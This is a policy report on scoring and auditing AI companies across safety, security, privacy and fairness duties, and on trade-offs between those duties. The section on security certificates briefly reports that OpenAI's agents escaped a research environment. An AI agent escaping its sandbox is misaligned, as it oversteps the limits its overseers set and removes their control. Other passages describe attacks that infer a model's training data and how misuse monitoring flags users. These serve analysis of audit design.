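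The researchers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect, because two people who each awarded points at random about half the time would agree on about 50% of their decisions. The researchers attributed their disagreements mainly to ambiguous wording, uncertainty about how it applied to each company, and the varying detail in companies' documents.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
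|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 50% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content (provenance) | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The average company scored 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 39%.

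Meta scored 67% overall, well above average, but zero for protecting model weights. Only three of the 30 indicators concern weights, so a zero on them lowers a company's overall score by at most 10 percentage points. Ten other companies also scored zero, and no company earned all three points. The commitment covers unreleased weights, so it applies to Meta's Llama models before their release, although Meta has less to protect than OpenAI because it lets anyone download them afterward.

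The 92% for provenance is high partly because Wang and colleagues gave many companies full marks when the duty didn't apply to them. Nine of the companies didn't make models that produce audio or images. The seven that did still averaged over 80%. If the other nine earned all 36 of their points because the duty didn't apply, leaving those points out would lower the overall average from 52% to about 48%.

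Companies that largely don't develop models got no such benefit on model weights. They needed published evidence to earn a point, even though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment made little sense for these companies. An inapplicable duty could therefore raise a company's total in one part of the study and lower it in another.

The way of averaging matters too. Counting every indicator equally gives public reporting more than three times the weight of rewards for outside reports. If every commitment counts equally instead, the average falls to 48%, and Microsoft overtakes Google by 74% to 72%. With equal indicators, Google leads by 77% to 73%. (The paper's text gives both companies and Anthropic higher totals than its table of indicators does, but the published average fits only the table.)

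### What happened to bias

The seventh commitment's title mentions bias, but the sentence the researchers used to create its four indicators does not. The indicators cover trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy and protecting children. Google earned all four points, and a company could do so without showing any work on discrimination.

Bias also appears elsewhere in the scoring rules. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the indicator on red-teaming coverage, which required a company's red-teaming to cover five subjects, including bias. Fairness and bias also appear in the wording attached to four of the seven public reporting indicators, including the indicator on reporting capabilities, which every company earned. The closest to a fairness indicator is the one on societal risks "such as fairness and bias", which can include other risks.

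Readers therefore can't extract a fairness score from the study. The White House's drafting is partly responsible, because bundling made fairness easy to omit, but the researchers could still have added a fifth indicator based on the title.

Yes-or-no scoring can also hide conflicts within a duty. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something that worked against them. Encryption also protects users' privacy, so neither a yes nor a no for protecting children would show the choice Meta had made between privacy and detection.

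Vague promises can be easier to score well on than specific ones. The clause on weights is the most specific of the eight and has the lowest average score. The seventh clause is among the vaguest and averages 55%, because the researchers accepted the minimum they could defend when the text gave no better standard.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The companies had promised to publish information only under the sixth commitment, on public reporting. They may also have good reasons to keep security measures secret, since a detailed account of how a company catches disloyal staff would help those staff avoid being caught. The 17% score for weights therefore doesn't mean that companies kept only 17% of their promise. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could reveal more without much risk.

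Other assessors might have scored some of these promises differently. A year after the first companies signed, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI full marks on that commitment. OpenAI may have changed the programme in the meantime. But because the clause covers both security holes and unsafe behaviour, an assessor who cares more about security holes will be easier to satisfy.

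Wang and colleagues blame the commitments' weaknesses on vague wording, identical promises from very different companies and the lack of any way for the public to check them. They don't blame bundling, but their study wasn't designed to detect its effects because it included no code that covered only one duty. Researchers could look for those effects by checking whether the two scorers disagreed more often about clauses that mix duties than about equally precise clauses that don't.

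### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the areas they know best. The institute averages the grades within each area, then averages the six results into one overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, and three companies failed.

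Anthropic's total had hardly changed from the 2.67 it received in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). But its grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+ and its grade for sharing information from A− to B+, while the other four grades rose. Someone who followed only the total would have missed these changes. Some of the difference may come from the index itself, which had gained an expert and two indicators.

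In another example, xAI ranks above DeepSeek overall (0.65 to 0.47) but did worse on current harms (F to D−). Reviewers cited reports that people had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including minors. xAI's better grades for its safety framework, risk assessment and information sharing outweighed its lower grade on current harms.

Ranking companies by their lowest grade wouldn't work well either. Six of the nine have at least one F, so Meta, which came fourth overall, would tie with Mistral, which came last.

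The index covers some of all four duties but is mostly about safety. User privacy is one of nine indicators for current harms. If reviewers weighted these nine equally, privacy would make up less than 2% of the total, and a drop in its privacy grade from A to F would lower a company's score by only about 0.07 points. Reviewers can choose their own weights, so the real figures may be higher or lower. Fairness has no indicator of its own, although at least one of the safety benchmarks in the index includes it. The institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it.

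Some indicators also take much less work to satisfy than others. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which is far easier than running a controlled trial of whether a model helps people cause harm. Both count towards the total, though in different areas.

The institute prints all six grades next to the total, so anyone can see that xAI failed on current harms. But it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

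A single score makes the findings easier to spread, which matters for codes that carry no penalties. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) could report the top three companies' results in one sentence. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a similar index, which covers how technology and telecommunications companies respect users' rights. The study found that the index's clear and newsworthy results had helped campaigners.

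### Hiroshima reports without a score

The OECD does not grade the organisations that answer its questionnaire on the G7's Hiroshima code, so it avoids the problems of averaging. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025) analysed the first round of answers and reported that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including tests that imitate attackers.

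Without a score, a strong answer on security can't cancel out a weak one on privacy, but readers have to compare the answers themselves. Hersey (2025) reported in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that the answers differed widely, partly because the questionnaire had little structure. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD also stresses that listing an organisation is not an endorsement or certification.

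The AI Safety Index uses participation as one of its indicators for information sharing. Participation is a reasonable measure of openness, but because it also counts toward the overall safety grade, a company can raise that grade slightly by submitting a report that nobody has verified.

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, and more than 50 organisations promised to complete it. According to OECD (2026), the new version has a clearer structure and separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. Wang and colleagues similarly recommended that codes set different commitments for companies with different roles. The changes should make answers easier to compare, but the questionnaire still relies on organisations to describe themselves.

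### What ESG ratings suggest

Finance offers better data on combined scores. ESG ratings grade companies on their environmental, social and governance performance, and investors use them to decide what to buy. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that the ratings move together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Credit ratings, which assess how likely a borrower is to default, have a correlation of 0.99.

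To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined them. They then divided the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement (56%):** agencies measure the same thing in different ways. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- **Scope (38%):** agencies include different things. One might consider lobbying while another leaves it out.
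- **Weight (6%):** agencies disagree about how much each category should count.

If AI scores behave similarly, arguing about weights will achieve little. Disagreement about scope is more closely related to bundling, since a broad label such as "ESG" or "trustworthy" lets each assessor decide what it covers. But the largest part of the disagreement comes from measurement, which would be a problem even in a score for a single duty.

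Separating the three subjects didn't produce more agreement either. The average correlation was 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance scores, compared with 0.54 for the total. This is the best evidence here against treating bundling as the main problem, but it isn't conclusive, because each subject is itself a mixture and random errors partly cancel out in a total.

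Berg and colleagues found one effect that looks like a cost of bundling. A company that scored well in one category tended to score well in the same agency's other categories, even after they controlled for the company and the category. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An assessor who admires a company's security might similarly be too generous about its privacy. Requiring a source and a quotation for every point, as Wang and colleagues did, should make this less likely. Experts who grade a whole area at their own discretion are probably more prone to it.

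The comparison with ESG has limits. Berg and colleagues studied whether agencies agree, not whether anyone can hold a company to account. Six agencies could agree perfectly on an average that hides a serious privacy failure. The 0.99 figure for credit ratings also doesn't show what would happen if assessors scored AI duties separately. Credit agencies have a single, well-defined outcome to predict, but they also work from financial reports whose standards have developed over a century.

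There is also far less AI data to compare. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in both Wang and colleagues' study and the 2026 index. Of these four, Google ranks third and Meta last in both, but OpenAI leads in the study and Anthropic leads in the index. The study and the index measure different things and use evidence from about 18 months apart, so comparing four companies can't show how much AI assessors disagree.

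## What audits of a single subject have found

If combining several duties makes it harder to see which one a company has failed, an audit of one duty should produce clearer findings. New York City is a good test case. Since July 2023, it has required employers to have certain hiring tools audited for race and sex bias, using a formula the city specifies. The audit covers only bias, so a good result for security can't hide a bad one for fairness.

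### New York's required ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, as under the four-fifths rule.

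If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor does this for each sex, each racial and ethnic group, and combinations such as Asian women. The employer or agency, not the vendor, must publish a summary of the audit on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. Penalties are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

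New York City's Local Law 144 specifies a measure of fairness, the impact ratio, but sets no minimum for it. In one of the city's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, far below the four-fifths threshold. That group contains only 12 people, but an employer could get the same result with 12,000 and still comply by publishing it. The employer might then face trouble under discrimination law.

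The measure for scores can also miss disparities among the highest scorers, because it compares only the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, 16 men and four women. The audit ratio would be 1, although men were four times as likely to get an interview.

### Employers that published nothing

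About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reported that 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (about 3%) a notice.

Wright and colleagues could not establish that any of the other employers had broken the law, despite the appearance of mass disobedience. Some may not have used such a tool or may still have been looking for an auditor. Others may have posted the report somewhere hard to find or decided that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

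The city's rules require an audit of a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same tool. One gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and interviews and references 30% each, so it needs an audit, while the other weights all three equally and doesn't need one. An applicant to both companies has no way to tell which one needs an audit.

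The phrase "more than any other criterion" is fairly exact, but whether it applies depends on how a company makes decisions internally, which outsiders can't observe. The law also provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is out of scope. In Bovens's terms, the employer can avoid giving an explanation, so nobody gets to the stage of judging it.

This discretion may also skew the published results. An employer with a poor ratio has a good reason not to publish it, because the figure could attract a discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues suggest that this may be why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8. Their study dates from an early period when few auditors offered the service, and the publication rate may have risen since.

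### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every bias audit of hiring tools published under New York City's Local Law 144 up to early November 2024. The city keeps no public register of these audits, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The researchers found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio, which compares a group's selection or scoring rate with that of the highest-rated group, was below 0.8.

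That finding is compatible with the earlier study's, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8, though the two sound very different. One of the city's examples covers 23 groups, three of which serve as the standard for comparison, so 20 could fall short. If each of the 20 had an independent 4% chance of doing so, 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio (1 − 0.96²⁰). Real ratios aren't independent and the samples differ, but the calculation shows how a small share of low ratios can be spread across a large share of audits.

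Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), a ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 27% (170 of 640) and the ratio would be 0.51. If all 250 were Black and the tool selected them all, Black applicants would have the highest rate of any racial group.

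Gerchick and colleagues applied the same method to the published audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure was 28%.

The rules also let employers share an audit based on their combined data, as long as each employer that has used the tool contributes some of its own. Suppose one employer selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while another selects 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. Each has a ratio of 0.5, but together they select 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, a ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) raises a similar objection to the city's guidance, which appears to merge data from different jobs and employers. Combining results can therefore hide failures in a single-subject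 audit, just as averaging across four duties can.

Auditors differed even in how they applied the formula. Under the city's definition no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the standard. Auditors may use artificial "test data" when an employer has too few real records. In at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats real people.

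### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

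Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. No court or tribunal has ruled on them. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells these audits, and DLA Piper advises employers, so both could benefit from stricter enforcement, but their accounts agree on the main figures.

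The choice of companies matters more, because all 32 came from lists of employers whose audits researchers had already found. So neither the department's check nor the Comptroller's repeat of it could show how many employers had failed to publish a required audit.

The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants also may not know that a tool assessed them, which makes it hard for them to complain. The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have had little evidence either way because so few complaints got through.

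The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the department could do so and rarely did.

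Enforcement may now change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a bigger budget, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making was one of Levine's early priorities. If compliance improves without a change to the law's text, that would be good evidence that weak enforcement was a large part of the problem.

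One clear advantage of the narrow duty was that, where an audit existed, the Comptroller's staff could check it against a list of requirements and identify specific defects. They could not have done this with the White House's promise of research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination".

### Privacy promises from ten AI companies

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has examined how developers of large AI models handle personal data. In October 2026 it announced that ten of them had changed or promised to change their practices. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The changes include clearer information about how personal data is used, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher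 assessments of safeguards.

The ICO expects developers that train models on personal data to:

- identify a lawful basis for using the data
- give people meaningful information about that use
- enable people to exercise their rights
- show that their safeguards materially reduce risk

A developer could meet some of these expectations and fail others. For example, a company could explain very well how it uses people's emails and still have no right to use them. A finding about "privacy" would therefore still combine several questions, though one regulator has the expertise to answer them all.

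The standards also vary between countries. Jameson's *Mind the gap* compares British expectations with those of the EU's data protection authorities and finds that they broadly align but differ on documentation and the treatment of especially sensitive data, so a developer might satisfy one regulator and not the other.

Poireault describes the promises of all ten companies together, so an Apple customer, for example, can't tell what Apple promised. The ICO could avoid this other kind of pooling, across companies instead of duties, by publishing a list of commitments for each company. A promise of "clearer" information is also hard to verify without knowing how unclear the information was before.

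Heaton (2026) notes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO accepts it is still unclear how people can get their details removed from a model that has already learned from them. A more precise or narrower promise would not provide a way to remove those details.

The ICO's main advantage over the White House in 2023 is its power to act. It says it is monitoring the companies' progress, and British law lets it order changes and fine companies up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It has opened formal investigations into X and xAI over the use of personal data in Grok and the chatbot's potential to produce harmful sexualised images. The companies' promises have more force because the ICO can investigate a company that breaks them, and it could still do so if the promises also covered security.

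### What a security certificate covers

Security has the most established audit market. Many technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have had SOC 2 audits, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to include any of four other categories, which are availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

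A type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. Both include the auditor's opinion. The full report is much more informative than a badge on a website, but companies usually show it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

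A customer who sees only the badge could easily assume that it covers privacy, even if the company left that category out. The badge also doesn't show which systems the auditor examined. A report on the customer-facing service would reveal little about a research environment like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July. The European code's security standard would allow a tester to measure whether an attacker with a stated budget could steal the model weights, but a SOC 2 audit usually doesn't measure this.

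The international standard ISO/IEC 27001 works similarly. A certification body checks that an organisation has a system for managing information security, within the scope stated on the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is now an equivalent for AI in general, and covers how a company manages a wide range of AI risks, including unfairness. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

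A 42001 certificate therefore bundles duties that a 27001 certificate keeps separate. But the audits for both mainly assess how a company manages its risks, not how much risk remains, so neither certificate establishes that an attack would fail or that a model treats people fairly. For anyone interested in results, testing security directly helps more than limiting a certificate to security.

### Separate conclusions in one audit

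The EU's Digital Services Act combines many duties in one audit without merging the findings. The largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. Under the European Commission's rules, the auditor assesses compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The platform must respond to any recommendations and publish the report, although it may remove confidential information.

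The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if the conclusion on any one obligation is negative. A platform whose only failure is not keeping a proper archive of its advertisements therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 15 obligations, including its duty to protect children. A parent or a regulator can tell them apart by reading the conclusion on each obligation.

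Regulators can also act on individual obligations. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches: the misleading design of its blue checkmarks, defects in its advertising archive, and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The fine followed the Commission's own investigation, not an audit. Although all three duties came from the same law, X and the public could see which ones it had broken.

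Even when an audit gives a separate conclusion for each obligation, one conclusion can cover several subjects, because a single obligation may include them all. One article of the act requires platforms to assess systemic risks that include illegal content, discrimination, breaches of privacy, and harm to elections and children. If an auditor gives that article a single negative conclusion, readers need the explanation to know which risk the platform neglected.

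### Auditing a whole AI company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors of the most advanced AI companies to examine several subjects together. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, they argue that published information isn't enough, because many important details are confidential and hard for non-specialists to interpret. They propose giving auditors secure access to models, training processes, internal records and staff.

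The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social problems such as addiction to chatbots. For each, the auditor would decide whether the company's claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet its own policies, the relevant regulations and the industry's best practice. This goes further than the White House accord, whose signatories must hire auditors by 31 December 2026 to check controls the companies design themselves.

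Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organisation because harm can arise from how its parts interact. For example, a model may pass every test its developer runs before release but still cause damage when staff use it internally. An auditor who examined only the released product would miss this.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the starting point for frontier AI generally. Level 2, a near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more confidential information, relies less on what the company says and looks more broadly at the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

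These levels describe how confident a reader can be in the findings, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at level 2 that a company's security is terrible. If companies advertised their level as they now advertise certificates, many customers would probably take a higher number to mean a safer product. A single level could also hide uneven evidence, for example if an auditor tested the company's security thoroughly but had to accept its word about misuse. Stating a level and a conclusion for each subject would avoid both problems.

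Brundage and colleagues call for reports that state an audit's scope, conclusions and reasoning as well as its level, so their proposal is compatible with separate findings. But it leaves out most of fairness and privacy. Discrimination isn't one of its four categories, and its example for personal data is theft, not use without permission. Several contributors to the paper belong to organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit professionally if audits become common. However, the paper also recommends a body to oversee auditors and other ways of paying them, which would make things harder for auditors who do poor work.

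Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Their usefulness will depend partly on whether auditors judge if a developer's safety framework is strict enough or, as with the White House accord, check only that the company's controls work as it intended.

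### What a fair comparison would need

These audits ask for very different kinds of conclusion:

| Audit | What the auditor concludes | What counts as failing |
|---|---|---|
| New York hiring law | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios for each group | No ratio fails; using a tool without an audit or publishing no summary breaks the law |
| SOC 2 | Whether controls met the chosen criteria | A qualified or adverse opinion |
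| Digital Services Act | Whether the platform met each obligation, plus an overall opinion | One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative |
| AI Assurance Levels (proposed) | Whether claims are true and practices meet policies, rules and best practice, with a stated level of confidence | Depends on the standards the auditor applies |

New York's experience is strong evidence that separating a duty from the others isn't enough to make it enforceable. The city's law covered a single subject, set a formula and named who had to comply, but employers could decide that it didn't apply to them, and the department rarely checked. This doesn't show that bundling is harmless, because nobody has tried adding security and privacy to the same law, and doing so might have made the results even harder to interpret.

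Comparing New York with the ICO or the Digital Services Act doesn't isolate the effect of bundling either. New York's hiring law may cover thousands of employers, many of them small, while the ICO dealt with ten large companies and can impose far bigger penalties. Any of these differences could explain why one regulator got more cooperation than another.

Audit reports under the Digital Services Act come closest to a controlled comparison, because each contains both separate conclusions and an overall opinion. The platform, law, auditor and evidence are the same for both, so any information missing from the overall opinion is missing only because the auditor combined the results. The comparison shows what information is lost, but not how the loss affects what regulators or companies do. To measure that, researchers could give regulators identical evidence about a company, show half of them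 one combined opinion and the other half separate findings, and compare which failures they choose to pursue.

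## When joint treatment helps, and how to keep duties separate within it

Separate findings for each duty show which one a company has failed, but they don't stop a team working on one duty from undermining another. Lin and colleagues give openness as an example. Explaining how a model works makes its faults easier to find, but may also show attackers where it is weak. A repair that removes a safety flaw may also give attackers a new way in.

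Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in their survey *SoK*, report that an effective defence against one machine-learning risk can make a model more or less vulnerable to others. They suspect that much of this depends on how far a model memorises its training examples instead of learning general patterns. Specialists who each test only their own duty would miss these side effects, which is the best argument for handling the duties together.

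### Defending a model can expose its training data

Attackers can fool an image classifier by changing a picture so slightly that people don't notice. Developers can defend against this with adversarial training, which means training the model on altered pictures until it classifies them correctly.

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested whether this defence makes it easier to find out which pictures a model learned from. They gave an attacker pictures that were equally likely to come from inside or outside the training data, so blind guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker guessed "inside" whenever the model's confidence in the right answer was above a threshold. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour images, the attacker was right 57.43% of the time against an ordinary model and up to 75.67%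 against an adversarially trained one.

The attacker's advantage over blind guessing, which is 2 × (A − 0.5) for an accuracy A, rose from about 15% to 51%, a factor of 3.5. It rose because adversarial training makes the model's answers stable around its training pictures, which gives each of those pictures more influence. The defended model classified 96% of altered training pictures correctly but only 47% of altered new ones, and the attacker could exploit that difference.

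The defence also lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered new pictures from 95% to 87%. A security team could therefore truthfully report success even though privacy and ordinary reliability had worsened. These were small image models, and Song and colleagues chose the threshold that most favoured the attacker, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical attack.

### Protecting privacy can cost small groups more

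Training with differential privacy usually makes a model less accurate. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) measured how that loss differs between groups. In one experiment, they created an underrepresented group by cutting the number of 8s in a set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500, then trained a model to read the digits.

| | Accuracy on 2s (common) | Accuracy on 8s (rare) |
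|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99% | 97% |
| Differential privacy (ε about 6) | 98% | 77% |

A model has to make large corrections to learn a rare digit. The privacy method shrinks those corrections and adds random noise, which obscures much of what remains. With shrinking alone, the model was still 93% accurate on the rare digit, 8, so most of the lost accuracy came from combining the two steps. The method also reduced a gender classifier's accuracy more on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training pictures, than on lighter-skinned ones.

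A regulator could measure this side effect. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) models a fairness regulator that measures the difference between groups in how much accuracy they lose to privacy. The 8s lost 20 percentage points and the 2s lost one, so the gap would be 19 points.

Later work has not found a reliable fix. Some researchers had suggested that the problem largely disappears if developers choose training settings specifically for private models. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*. This sometimes improved the balance between accuracy and fairness but didn't reliably remove the gap. Trying many settings on the same data also leaks some private information.

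There is less evidence on language models, and it is more mixed. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compares VaultGemma, a small model trained entirely with differential privacy (ε = 2), with two similar models trained without it. In one test, a model rates pairs of sentences that differ mainly in whether they contain a stereotype. An unbiased model would rate the stereotyped sentence higher 50% of the time. VaultGemma did so 58% of the time, and the other two models 63% and 64%.

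That improvement did not carry over consistently to the text the models wrote. In tests that involved predicting people's income, creditworthiness or risk of reoffending, all three models did little better than guessing, so those results provide almost no evidence about fairness. VaultGemma also differs from each of the other models in size or design, so privacy may not explain all of the difference in their results.

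Training a language model with differential privacy can also make it less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained a model on Wikipedia articles that were new to it and then asked it to write articles on the same subjects. They split its output into individual claims and checked them against the originals. For articles about AI, 37.7% of claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The last figure is slightly below the 32.9% the model achieved before training on the articles.

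This was an old model that made many mistakes under any settings, so the percentages wouldn't apply to a current one. But at a hospital that uses a model to write discharge summaries, a privacy specialist who knew only ε wouldn't know that false statements had become more common.

### Fixing one risk in a language model

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *One Risk Down, Another Up*. They examined 32 language models that developers had modified to reduce harmful content, bias or leaks of private information. They ran each model and its unmodified version five times on tests of nine risks, and looked at the risks that the modification wasn't meant to affect.

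Of 166 such comparisons, 128 (77%) showed a statistically significant change in the other risk, which got worse in 83 cases and better in 45. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results. Whether the other risk rose or fell depended on which duty the fix served. Among the 18 models that Meng and colleagues modified themselves, fixes for bias worsened privacy in 14 of 17 comparisons, while fixes for harmful content reduced other risks about twice as often as they increased them.

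Weak tests missed some of the damage. One model trained to forget harmful information refused direct requests for private data as often as before. But when the researchers tried to extract real email addresses from it, they succeeded 60% more often than with the unmodified version.

Joint work can also produce better repairs. Meng and colleagues identified neurons, small units inside the model, that pushed two risks in opposite directions, and kept them fixed while training the rest of the model. In five selected cases, this offset between 35% and 196% of the increase that repairing one risk caused in the other, and the repair still met its target. A figure above 100% means the other risk ended up lower than it started. Testing for a single duty would not have revealed those neurons. But the models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and the study left out the external filters that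 companies also rely on.

### Monitoring for misuse without keeping every conversation

Some conflicts concern how a company runs its service. To protect privacy, it should keep as little data as possible, but it may need records of past requests to detect an attacker who spreads a plan over many requests that look harmless individually.

Suppose 1% of an ordinary user's requests look suspicious, compared with 10% of an attacker's, and each sends 50 independent requests. If the company investigates anyone who sends one suspicious request, it will investigate about 40% of ordinary users. If it waits for five suspicious requests, it will investigate only about 0.015% of them and still catch 57% of attackers. With a million ordinary users, waiting for five reduces false alarms from roughly 395,000 to 150. But a company can't apply this threshold if it deletes each request immediately and keeps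 no other record of it.

Anthropic says it keeps data from its most capable models because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. In June 2026 it stopped promising zero retention to businesses using those models. It now keeps their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes another solution to the same problem. OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, is meant to detect patterns across related requests without OpenAI retaining any prompts or answers. Axios reported that the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Anthropic has since begun to offer a compromise that lets business customers keep the monitoring data on cloud systems they control.

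These designs suggest that the conflict is partly a technical problem, which security and privacy specialists are more likely to solve together. To judge which design works best, an outsider would need to know how much misuse each one catches, how many innocent customers it flags and what data it leaves behind.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) offers another way to limit the data. It describes a monitor for signs that a chatbot may be harming users psychologically, and recommends scoring the chatbot's replies but not users' messages. Developers would test the monitor on artificial conversations so that staff needn't routinely read real ones. This approach is better suited to detecting faults in a model's behaviour than to detecting attackers, whose own messages may be the best evidence against them.

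Data kept for monitoring can also end up with the police. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines what major American AI companies tell users about this. It counts a policy as describing how the company reviews conversations only if the policy sets out a procedure, such as automated detection or human review. Reserving the right to decide that someone broke the rules isn't enough. The same standard would be sensible for voluntary codes.

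### Gaps between teams and duplicated work

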